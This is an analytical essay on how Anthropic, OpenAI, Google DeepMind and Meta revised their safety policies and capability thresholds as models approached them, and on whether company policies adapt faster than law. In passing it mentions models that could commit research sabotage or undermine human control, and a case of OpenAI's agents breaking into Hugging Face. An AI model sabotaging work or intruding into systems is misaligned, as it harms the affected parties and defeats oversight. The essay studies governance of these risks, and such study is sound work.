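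Anthropic's policy lets it act on what it will "observe or expect", so it could make this determination without proof from a current model. This is sensible for a threshold about speed because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced the models. A company that waited for a clear trend would recognise the acceleration late, as Anthropic admits it has done before.

But outsiders can check expectations less easily than test results. Anthropic did not name the future models it meant, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts METR saw, so METR could not publish them. Well-informed people can also forecast badly. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Under the same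 provision, a company with an optimistic view of safety could expect slower progress and postpone its determination.

In this case Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expectations, earlier than current models required. Zinner found no announcement of the determination on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom, and the company wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later Anthropic announced its voluntary training delay and 14-day wait.

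## Have thresholds been moved as models came near them?

A company can avoid having to add stronger safeguards, without breaking any rule, by raising a threshold just before a model would reach it. But a company may also make the same change at the same point to correct a mistake in an early threshold, because such mistakes come to light when a model gets close to the threshold.

Anthropic's edits are the easiest to follow because it has published nine versions of its RSP. The table compares successive texts, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

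| Version | Old wording, shortened | New wording, shortened | Anthropic's stated reason | A major model near that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | One threshold for AI research | Two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically faster scaling | To clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, five weeks earlier |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security covers insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | It also leaves out anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights | Theft by a few employees adds little risk | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
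| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Both research thresholds | Only the higher one | Part of a complete rewrite | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | Readers could mistake the old wording for a doubling of researchers' productivity | Mythos, which Anthropic was holding back |
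| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Standing in for a leading specialist, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | To track the threat better | Claude Mythos 5, two weeks later |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Twice the pace expected without AI's help | Also twice the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Steady progress should not count | Claude Mythos 5, a month earlier |

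Timing alone does not prove a motive. If a company releases a major model every seven weeks, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, a random date has a two in seven chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. The edit of May 2025 is harder to put down to chance. Anthropic had released no major model for 87 days before Opus 4, and a random date in that gap would fall in the last eight days, as the edit did, only about 9 per cent of the time. The release probably did prompt the edit, but it could have shown Anthropic either that the rule was bad or that the company was about to fail it.

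### Which employees the ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but only against "basic insider risk" in version 2.2. Basic risk comes from people who neither have access to the systems that process model weights nor can request it. Anyone with that access, even for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill and falls outside the standard. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, but their exclusion appears only in a footnote, and both versions list internal employees among the attackers the standard covers.

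Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. It argued that the danger from a model that helps novices make weapons comes from large numbers of people using it without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make this possible. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The danger from a model that automates research is mostly that the model itself will commit sabotage, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

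The argument about weapons is only partly persuasive. A jailbreak posted online does reach many people quickly, but so would stolen weights, and Anthropic could not repair that damage by updating a filter, since a thief would not have to run its classifiers. Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic admits that its tests against misuse may be impossible to pass if weights are released, because users could probably remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

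The number of potential thieves is also a poor guide to the harm one of them could do. If, to use invented figures, 200 employees can request access and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1 per cent. That may be tolerable for some models, but a company cannot show that it is by pointing out that 200 is a small number.

The argument about research does not fit well with the rest of version 2.2, which requires ASL-3 security for a model that automates an entry-level researcher's work. If theft hardly matters for such a model, it is unclear why Anthropic made a standard against theft one of its two main requirements.

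All these reasons already applied on 31 March, when Anthropic published the broader wording. Over the next six weeks, it was preparing to release a model under the standard for the first time. A security team checking its controls line by line would discover which requirements made little sense, and also which ones it could not meet. Knowing whether Anthropic's controls would have satisfied the old wording would do the most to settle the question, but Anthropic did not state this in the change log.

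Anthropic had already narrowed a security standard in October 2024, when it dropped protection against distillation from the ASL-2 standard. Distillation means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic said this was a concern for more capable models and that models under ASL-2 had not reached harmful thresholds. By that reasoning the protection belonged in ASL-3, but the ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 of the policy does not mention distillation.

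### Three definitions of an advanced weapons threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for advanced weapons in version 2.1 of its policy and has worded it three ways in 14 months. Under the first wording, a model would cross the threshold if it could substantially improve a moderately resourced state's weapons development. Anthropic defined this as helping people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed team. It expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for such a model but had not yet defined them.

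Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the state programme in the threshold with "threat actors", such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model that could "significantly help" them would cross the threshold, but only if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic also lowered the safeguards it promised to apply whether or not other developers did the same. They are now at ASL-3 strength, but cover more uses.

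The same rewrite narrowed the threshold for known weapons. Version 2.2 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological ones with serious potential for catastrophe. This brought the text closer to Anthropic's practice, since its first ASL-3 classifiers had covered only biological weapons. Version 3.0 also left out a useful definition from version 2.2, which required Anthropic to judge a model by comparing what funded attackers with no expertise could achieve with it in up to a year against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

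The May 2026 edit made the threshold for novel weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to take the place of a world-leading specialist through the whole process, whereas significant help used to be enough. But the weapon now need only be comparable to COVID-19. The edit also introduced a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

The edit therefore loosened the threshold for some possible models and tightened it for others. A model that gave a team significant help with a weapon ten times as deadly as COVID-19, but could not replace the specialist, would cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross only the new one.

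Claude Mythos 5 may have been a model of the first sort. In its system card of 9 June 2026, two weeks after the edit, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Such help is close to what the old wording described. Mythos 5 still might not have crossed the old threshold, because the help might not have extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

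Anthropic had a fairly weak motive to avoid this threshold. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, the policy would have required wider ASL-3 protections and advice to policymakers, neither of which would have delayed the model for long. Version 2.2 had been stricter, and the company expected that crossing the threshold would require ASL-4. Still, announcing that a model could help create new biological weapons might have alarmed customers and governments.

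In the change log, Anthropic explained the revision only briefly, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Its August Risk Report later covered the revised weapons and research thresholds in separate sections.

### The lower research thresholds disappear

Anthropic has rewritten its rules on autonomous AI more often than any of its other rules. In 2023, a model able to copy itself and keep itself running would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 of the policy turned this threshold into a checkpoint, reached when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger a higher standard.

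Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI research. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 announcement that a model able to do complex research independently would need stronger security, potentially ASL-4 or higher. Five months later, version 2.1 divided the threshold in two. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and a reasoned case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Only a model that dramatically accelerated progress would need at least ASL-4 security. The split made the rules clearer, but it also applied the weaker security standard to entry-level research, a question the announcement had left open.

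In version 3.0, Anthropic removed both the checkpoint and the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, though this judgment was becoming harder to make. This is the clearest case of a company removing a threshold as its models came near it.

The defence is that the old threshold had become too subjective to use. Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for models that could plausibly commit sabotage, which a model might well reach before it could do a junior researcher's whole job. The new threshold may therefore apply sooner, but it carries a weaker commitment, because Anthropic promises only to describe the risk in its Risk Reports.

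In the same version, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. It had just deleted two earlier thresholds. The sentence remains in version 3.4, but the company has not added any such thresholds.

### What doubled progress means

Anthropic now relies mainly on the higher research threshold, which depends on how fast AI improves. It measures that pace with a single number, effective scale. Effective scale has grown ninefold if a model performs as well as one trained by last year's methods with nine times the computing power.

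In its illustration, which first appeared in version 3.1, Anthropic assumes that computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year. Together, these gains produce ninefold growth (3 × 3), so two years' progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

If effective scale normally grows by a factor of g in a year, progress at r times that pace gives growth of g to the power r. When normal growth is 9-fold, 18-fold growth is therefore only about 1.3 times the normal pace, not twice. In this example, effective scale doubles every 3.8 months at the normal pace and every 1.9 months at the threshold.

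In version 2.2, Anthropic used a higher baseline. It estimated that each year from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew by a factor of 4.2, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training added a further factor of 3. Together these come to about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The next table applies both baselines.

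| Pace compared with normal | Growth in a year if the baseline is 9 times | Growth in a year if the baseline is 35 times |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 times | 35 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 27 times | 207 times |
| 1.97 times as fast | 76 times | About 1,100 times |
| Twice as fast (the threshold) | 81 times | 1,225 times |

Both figures, about 1,000 and 81, represent two years' progress in one, so the fall from the first to the second does not mean that Anthropic made the threshold twelve times easier to reach. The baseline of 9 is only an illustration, but the table shows how much the verdict depends on the baseline. If the true baseline were 35, a year of 81-fold growth would be only 1.24 times as fast as normal.

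The most important change in version 3.1 is the baseline for measuring progress. In versions 2.1 to 3.0, Anthropic compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024, a fixed period that outsiders can study. Since April 2026 it has used the pace it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Nobody can observe that pace, so Anthropic has to estimate it, and an outsider who disagrees must argue about how fast the company would have progressed without that contribution.

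Version 3.1 made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would now cross it even if progress had not doubled. It also made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Productivity is easier to double than progress, so anyone who had thought doubling it was enough under version 3.0 would see the edit as loosening the policy.

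Anthropic described this edit inconsistently. On its policy page, Anthropic called the edit minor and said it did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's change log, Anthropic called the changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that this one involved "some substantive changes". A reader who saw only the policy page would have had less reason to compare the texts.

#### The second baseline

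Version 3.4 added the condition that progress must be twice the fastest extended pace Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose effective scale once grew ninefold a year without such help and would now grow only threefold, but still grows ninefold with AI's help. This meets version 3.1's test for doubled progress, because two years at the slower pace would also give ninefold growth (3 × 3). It doesn't meet version 3.4's test, because scale would have to grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

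The policy also used to require only that a continued trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, whereas now greater acceleration must seem likely. Both edits make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic reasonably wanted to exclude AI that only keeps a slowing trend going, but since version 3.0 the policy has had no lower research threshold that might cover such AI.

The edit may have delayed Anthropic's finding that it had met the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect. Zinner quotes the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic called its models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". If they were, progress would have been slower without them, so Anthropic's pace would have looked faster against the old baseline than against the new one. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether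 the difference would have put Anthropic over the threshold. In November the company declared the threshold met under the stricter wording, so the edit postponed that finding by four months at most.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made the largest changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the first version, from December 2023, it rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In the second version, it kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it published the second version.

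OpenAI said that the two lower levels, Low and Medium, had played no practical part in its work. Removing them probably had little effect on its safeguards, because the strict requirements began at High. But outsiders lost a warning, because a move from Low to Medium had shown them that a danger was growing before any safeguard was required.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion as a category is more serious. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The old framework barred it from releasing a model that was still rated High in any area after safeguards, so every model it had released was at most Medium in persuasion. Dropping the category therefore freed no existing model from a High-level requirement, but it ended OpenAI's commitment to hold back a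 future model for being too persuasive.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which suggests it thought a sensible threshold for persuasion could be set. The same version extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In February 2025 it had already added an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro one month after the February update and Gemini 3 two months after the September update, so DeepMind tightened its framework about as close to major releases as Anthropic did when it loosened its own policy on several occasions.

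Meta's Critical level depends partly on what rivals have released, so it can loosen without any edit to the policy. Comparing versions of the text would not reveal the change.

### A test for telling correction from loosening

Four questions help to separate the two explanations for an edit that makes a threshold harder to reach or a safeguard weaker:

- **Did the company make the change before it knew the results?** A company that does not yet know how its model will score, or whether its controls will pass, cannot choose the wording to suit them.
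- **Would the new wording have altered a decision?** An edit that leaves every past and pending decision the same is probably harmless. One that spares a model from safeguards needs a much better reason.
- **Did the company publish a redline?** A text with every addition and deletion marked makes it hard to hide a loosening, though it does not make the loosening any smaller.
- **Did anyone outside the company approve it?** An outside body that could refuse would have no product to release and could ask for the evidence.

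Nobody outside the companies approved any of the edits discussed here. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its consent, and the other companies also approve their own changes. The table covers the other three questions.

| Edit | Before results were known? | Could it have altered a decision? | Redline? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold split (2.1) | Probably, for Opus 4 | Yes, for a model that automates entry-level research | None listed | Clarification that settled on weaker security |
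| Insiders excluded (2.2) | Probably not | Perhaps, for the security of Opus 4 | Yes | Loosening, with a weak reason |
| Entry-level threshold removed (3.0) | No | Yes, for models after Opus 4.6 | None listed | Loosening |
| New baseline for progress (3.1) | Unclear | Perhaps, on the productivity reading | Yes | Partly a correction, but harder to check |
| Novel weapons redefined (3.3) | Probably not | Perhaps, for Mythos 5 | Yes | Mixed |
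| Second baseline added (3.4) | Probably not | Perhaps, for the August Risk Report | Detailed change log | Correction that raised the threshold |
| Persuasion dropped (OpenAI) | Probably not | No released model; perhaps a later one | List of changes | Loosening for future models |

The entries on timing are inferences from release dates, because companies rarely publish when they learned a result. A model two weeks from release has normally finished most of its tests, and by mid-May 2025 Anthropic must have had a good idea of how its security compared with the ASL-3 standard.

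The question about decisions is the most informative of the four, and the companies leave it largely unanswered. "Perhaps" appears so often in the table because an outsider can compare the wordings of the thresholds but cannot test the new model against the old threshold.

In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines (marked-up comparisons with the previous version) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Redlines would have been most useful for those three, which made the larger changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but readers could follow a table of each deleted commitment and its replacement. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before any change took effect, but since version 3.0 it may publish on the day the change takes effect.

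### Were the early thresholds only guesses?

The companies' best defence is that they had to guess where to set the first thresholds. Anthropic's documents support this. In the change log for October 2024, Anthropic described its original autonomy threshold as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. In a footnote to version 2.2, it admitted being unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. By July 2026 it had written that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

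This defence explains the timing well. Nobody learns much about a threshold for automated research while models can barely write a working program. A company has the most evidence, and the most reason to consider the wording carefully, when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic had promised in version 2.1 to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards.

The idea that these changes corrected rough first guesses explains their direction less well. If the first guesses were as likely to be too lax as too strict, corrections should go both ways. Five of Anthropic's edits clearly weakened an existing rule: the demotion of the autonomy threshold, the loss of the sixfold buffer, the exclusion of insiders, the removal of the entry-level threshold, and the second baseline. If each were an independent correction with an even chance of going either way, all five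 would weaken the rules only about 3 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates the case, because these five were chosen for having weakened a rule. But when Anthropic tightened its policy, it mostly did so by adding thresholds for dangers that were still some way off, such as the one for state weapons programmes in 2025.

A supporter can answer that the first thresholds were strict on purpose. A company that knows little can sensibly set a threshold too low and raise it later, so honest corrections will mostly look like loosening. Anthropic warned in 2024 that tests fixed in advance might be "overly conservative". It has also tightened a threshold that its models were approaching at least once, when it lowered the scale of harm for novel weapons from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

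But if a company set a strict first threshold because it did not know how great the danger was, it should relax that threshold only after learning that the danger is smaller than it feared. Anthropic claimed to have learned this for the autonomy threshold. For the entry-level research threshold, it claimed instead that it could no longer tell with confidence whether its models had crossed it. Growing uncertainty is a reason to replace a test with a better one, but not evidence that the original threshold was too strict. The argument that early thresholds were guesswork also does not cover the insider exclusion, which changed a security standard. Anthropic did not need to wait for a more capable model to find out who could reach its weights.

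A company could remove much of the suspicion with little effort by judging its next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 without new experiments. It would only have had to add whether the weapons the model could significantly help with might do far more damage than COVID-19.

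## Do company policies adapt faster than law, and does that help?

Anthropic has edited its thresholds within weeks of a model's release, which few legislatures could do. Supporters of self-regulation see this speed as an advantage over law, since AI models improve much faster than governments usually legislate. How much faster companies adapt depends on what one compares, and how much that helps depends on which parts of a policy they change.

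### How often companies revise their policies

The table gives revision dates for three leading policies. For Anthropic, these are the effective dates listed in version 3.4 of its policy.

| Policy | Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
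| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | First | 18 December 2023 | – |
| | Second | 15 April 2025 | 484 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | First | 17 May 2024 | – |
| | Second | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| | Third | 22 September 2025 | 230 |

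Anthropic revised its policy eight times in 1,023 days, an average of once every 128 days, though the median interval was 43.5 days. The first four revisions took 889 days and the next four took only 134. Version 3.4 has lasted longer than any of the four versions before it. Zinner still linked to it as the current policy on 12 November 2026, 127 days after it took effect.

The number of versions makes Anthropic's policy look more adaptable than it was. Only versions 2.0 and 3.0 were broad rewrites, and they came 497 days apart. Most other revisions changed a few provisions. Small edits can still be useful. For example, readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic published new wording 37 days later.

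OpenAI has been much slower. On 28 September 2026 it was still working on new rules, and its second framework had been in place for 531 days, longer than the first had lasted. It could have written the missing standard for Critical models at any time, but it had not done so when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

A company's policy can also lag behind its practice, much as a law does. OpenAI's new training rules and Anthropic's 14-day wait both took effect before the companies wrote them into their policies.

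A company needs to revise a vague policy less often. In 2024 Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve specific tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. It now considers detailed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. Its staff can change their view of what makes an argument strong without publishing a new version of the policy.

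### How long laws take

A company's edit to its own policy is more like a regulator's update of rules under an existing law than the passage of a new law. Anthropic's board amends an existing document that applies to one company, whereas legislators have to create a duty, decide who must obey it and win a majority. A fairer comparison for the passage of a law is the spread of responsible scaling policies across the industry.

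Safety policies spread among AI companies little or no faster than California passed a law requiring them. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and it took until late 2025 for at least twelve companies to have one. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 694 days after Wiener introduced SB 1047. From that day it applied to every large developer it covers, whether or not the developer had wanted a policy.

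The European Union took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, with no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Parliament and the member states added these rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. The delay had one benefit, because a quicker law would probably have left those models out.

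New York was faster. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models falls between a company policy and a law. It sets out in detail how a developer can meet duties that the AI Act states in general terms. Independent experts began work on it at a meeting on 30 September 2024 and took comments from about a thousand participants. They published three drafts, then the final text on 10 July 2025, 283 days after the first meeting and ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May.

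The next table compares these periods with the speed of AI progress, using Anthropic's estimate that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles roughly every four months.

| Process | Days | Doublings of task length in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Median interval between versions of Anthropic's RSP | 43.5 | 0.4 |
| Google DeepMind's first framework to its second | 263 | 2.2 |
| EU Code of Practice, first meeting to final text | 283 | 2.3 |
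| New York's RAISE Act, introduction to signature | About 290 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's first framework to its second | 484 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's first rewrite to its second | 497 | 4.1 |
| California, introduction of SB 1047 to signature of SB 53 | 600 | 4.9 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 9.8 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to powers over general-purpose models | 1,929 | 15.8 |

At the current pace, task length grows by about 28 per cent over Anthropic's median interval and would grow about thirtyfold over the 600 days that California took. Applying that pace to every period overstates how much AI improved while the EU was negotiating in 2021 and 2022.

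In the table, Anthropic's small edits came far faster than any law, but the time between its major rewrites, and between OpenAI's, was about as long as some state laws took from start to finish. The EU's experts, with a thousand people commenting, took about as long as the gap between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. A company may not work on its policy for most of the time between versions, so Anthropic could perhaps have rewritten the RSP much sooner if it had wanted to.

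Anthropic's small edits are the only revisions in the table that keep up with task length doubling every four months. The gap may widen. If task length began to double every two months, in line with METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, every figure in the last column would double.

### Where fast revision helps

Fast revision is most useful for correcting tests and technical rules. After a year with its first policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed "more flexibility". If California had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to lengthen the three-month testing interval or drop the original autonomy threshold. Anthropic made both changes in a single revision.

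The computing power thresholds in existing laws have the same weakness. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, developers use three times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a company whose largest model took 10^25 calculations to train will pass 10^26 about 25 months later, so the higher threshold only postpones the problem.

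A fixed limit can also miss dangerous models. In the same illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so two years later a developer can reach a given ability with a ninth of the computing power. An ability that once required a model above the limit may then appear in a model well below it. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger.

A company can also try out a new safeguard before anyone knows how to write it into law. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and by the end of November Anthropic was using its 14-day wait as an experiment. Drafting a law took longer. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In it, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal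 affairs team, explained that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to be in the bill and that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language.

Anthropic intended its policy to be a model for others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying it had hoped such policies would become voluntary standards or inform AI laws, and admitting that only some of this had happened. thezvi, generally a critic, agrees that SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the idea of a framework. But by the time a legislature has copied a company's policy, the company may have changed it. Anthropic adopted version 3.0, which replaced the policy California's legislators had known, only 54 days after SB 53 took effect.

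Companies have added new dangers to their policies more slowly than their freedom to revise would suggest. On 12 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's policy still had no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic may think its other rules cover cyberattacks well enough. Even so, it revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026, though the year's best-known incident involved a different danger.

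### Why a commitment needs to last

A promise about future models is useful only if it lasts until those models exist. Anthropic's general promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards lasted 889 days. Its threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work lasted 330 days. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 6.5-fold in 330 days, so a threshold that was far off when Anthropic published it could be close by the time the company removed it.

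Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, after work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that announces it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. If people believe it, they build elsewhere and nobody needs the defences. But people know that once the houses are there, the government will have good reason to protect them and will be free to change its mind, so they build on the flood plain anyway.

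A company loses nothing by promising to pause while its models are weak, and it may gain the trust of recruits and officials. Once a model reaches the threshold, keeping the promise means giving up revenue, and the company can amend its policy instead. Rivals who foresee the amendment will not slow down. The power to revise can therefore weaken the promise even if the company never uses it, and the faster the company can revise, the less others can rely on the policy.

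Anthropic revised its policy five times in the year to 8 July 2026. If each revision had a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of weakening a given clause, someone who relied on that clause at the start of the year would have had a 41 per cent chance of finding it weaker by the end. An engineer choosing an employer could accept that uncertainty, but a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary should worry more, because the company can withdraw a promise in a day and a law to replace it might take two years.

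thezvi concluded that version 3.0 was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and advised readers to plan accordingly. This is a fair description of much of the document, and Anthropic says something similar about its Frontier Safety Roadmap. A published plan is still useful, since it tells outsiders what the company is working on. But it gives a rival very little reason to hold back.

Anthropic defended its February rewrite by saying that circumstances had changed. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a promise to halt all training, but it would also apply to almost any burdensome promise, since a company can usually point to something that has changed.

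### Laws can weaken before they apply

Recent experience only partly supports the assumption, often made by supporters of legislation, that a law may be slow but is at least hard to drop. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. New York also amended the RAISE Act before it applied to anyone, because Hochul had agreed to sign it only with changes.

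Companies lobby against laws, and have the most reason to just before a law begins to cost them money. Legislators may also decide, sometimes correctly, that a rule is unworkable. A law that has not yet taken effect therefore faces some of the same pressures as a threshold that a model is about to reach.

The Commission proposed the European postponement in November 2025, about 250 days before it took effect. The Parliament and the member states both had to agree, so opponents had time to take their objections to people who could refuse it. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect, so outsiders could object only afterwards.

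### Ways to keep both speed and commitment

A company could keep most of its speed in revising its policy by tightening rules at once but giving 60 days' public notice before loosening one. If Anthropic had owed such notice when it narrowed its rule on insiders in May 2025, the broader rule would still have been in force when it released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The company would have had to meet that rule, postpone the release or admit that it was breaking its policy.

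A notice period has two weaknesses. First, the company can give notice early, once it sees that a model under development will cause difficulty. Applying a looser rule only to models whose training starts after the notice period ends would be safer, since nobody can know how they will score. Second, some edits loosen a threshold for one kind of model and tighten it for another, as the May 2026 change to the novel weapons threshold did. During the notice period, a company could follow whichever wording is stricter for the model in question.

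Redlines let readers see a change but not stop it. Anthropic does better with its Roadmap, archiving former goals with their original wording and target dates. For the jailbreak goal it completed in October, it kept the February text and explained how it had judged success. Archiving every deleted safety commitment in the same way would make a retreat much harder to overlook.

Approval by an outsider would be a stronger check. Anthropic currently only consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it loosens a rule, but it could require the trustees' consent. It has expanded their powers quickly before. Version 3.2, which came less than a month after version 3.1, gave them the right to approve outside reviewers. However, a company facing a possible veto might write rules so general that it never needs to amend them. A veto would therefore work best for a short list of specific promises, such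 as when to halt training or how much risk to accept, with staff still free to change the tests.

A company that cannot keep a commitment could also suspend it instead of deleting it. The company would announce which rule it was suspending, for which model and until what date, and the rule would then return unless the company publicly renewed the suspension. Outsiders could still judge the company's conduct against the original rule. Central banks sometimes use similar escape clauses. A company could renew a suspension indefinitely, but it would have to defend its decision each time.

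#### Leaving the numbers to an agency

Legislators can also make law quicker to update by writing the basic duty into a statute and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency. The AI Act does this for its computing-power threshold. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either extends the period. Even with time for drafting, the EU could probably change the number in less than a year, while the Act itself took more than three.

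California considered delegating updates to a state agency but then dropped most of that plan. SB 1047 would have had an agency set the computing threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them, so an outdated definition will stay in force long after the state has identified it.

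An American federal agency must normally give notice of a new rule by publishing a draft, consider public comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before putting it into effect. It can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency. A company's board could adopt the same procedure for changes to its scaling policy without waiting for a law.

An agency also has weaknesses. It needs staff who understand the technology, and the companies it supervises pay such people far more. METR needed about eleven weeks, with access to internal data, to estimate the pace of progress at one company. Lawsuits can delay a new rule for years. A new government can also use its control of the agency to loosen thresholds. A statute could reduce this last danger by letting the agency tighten a threshold alone but requiring a legislative vote to loosen it, though some thresholds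 would then stay too strict for too long.

Amodei's proposed federal law would delegate model testing to government agencies or licensed private bodies and let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's earlier draft bill, according to Cimino, was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. A judge can rule on a new danger without waiting for anyone to amend a threshold. But Anthropic released two major models 48 days apart in autumn 2026, and a contested case could easily last longer.

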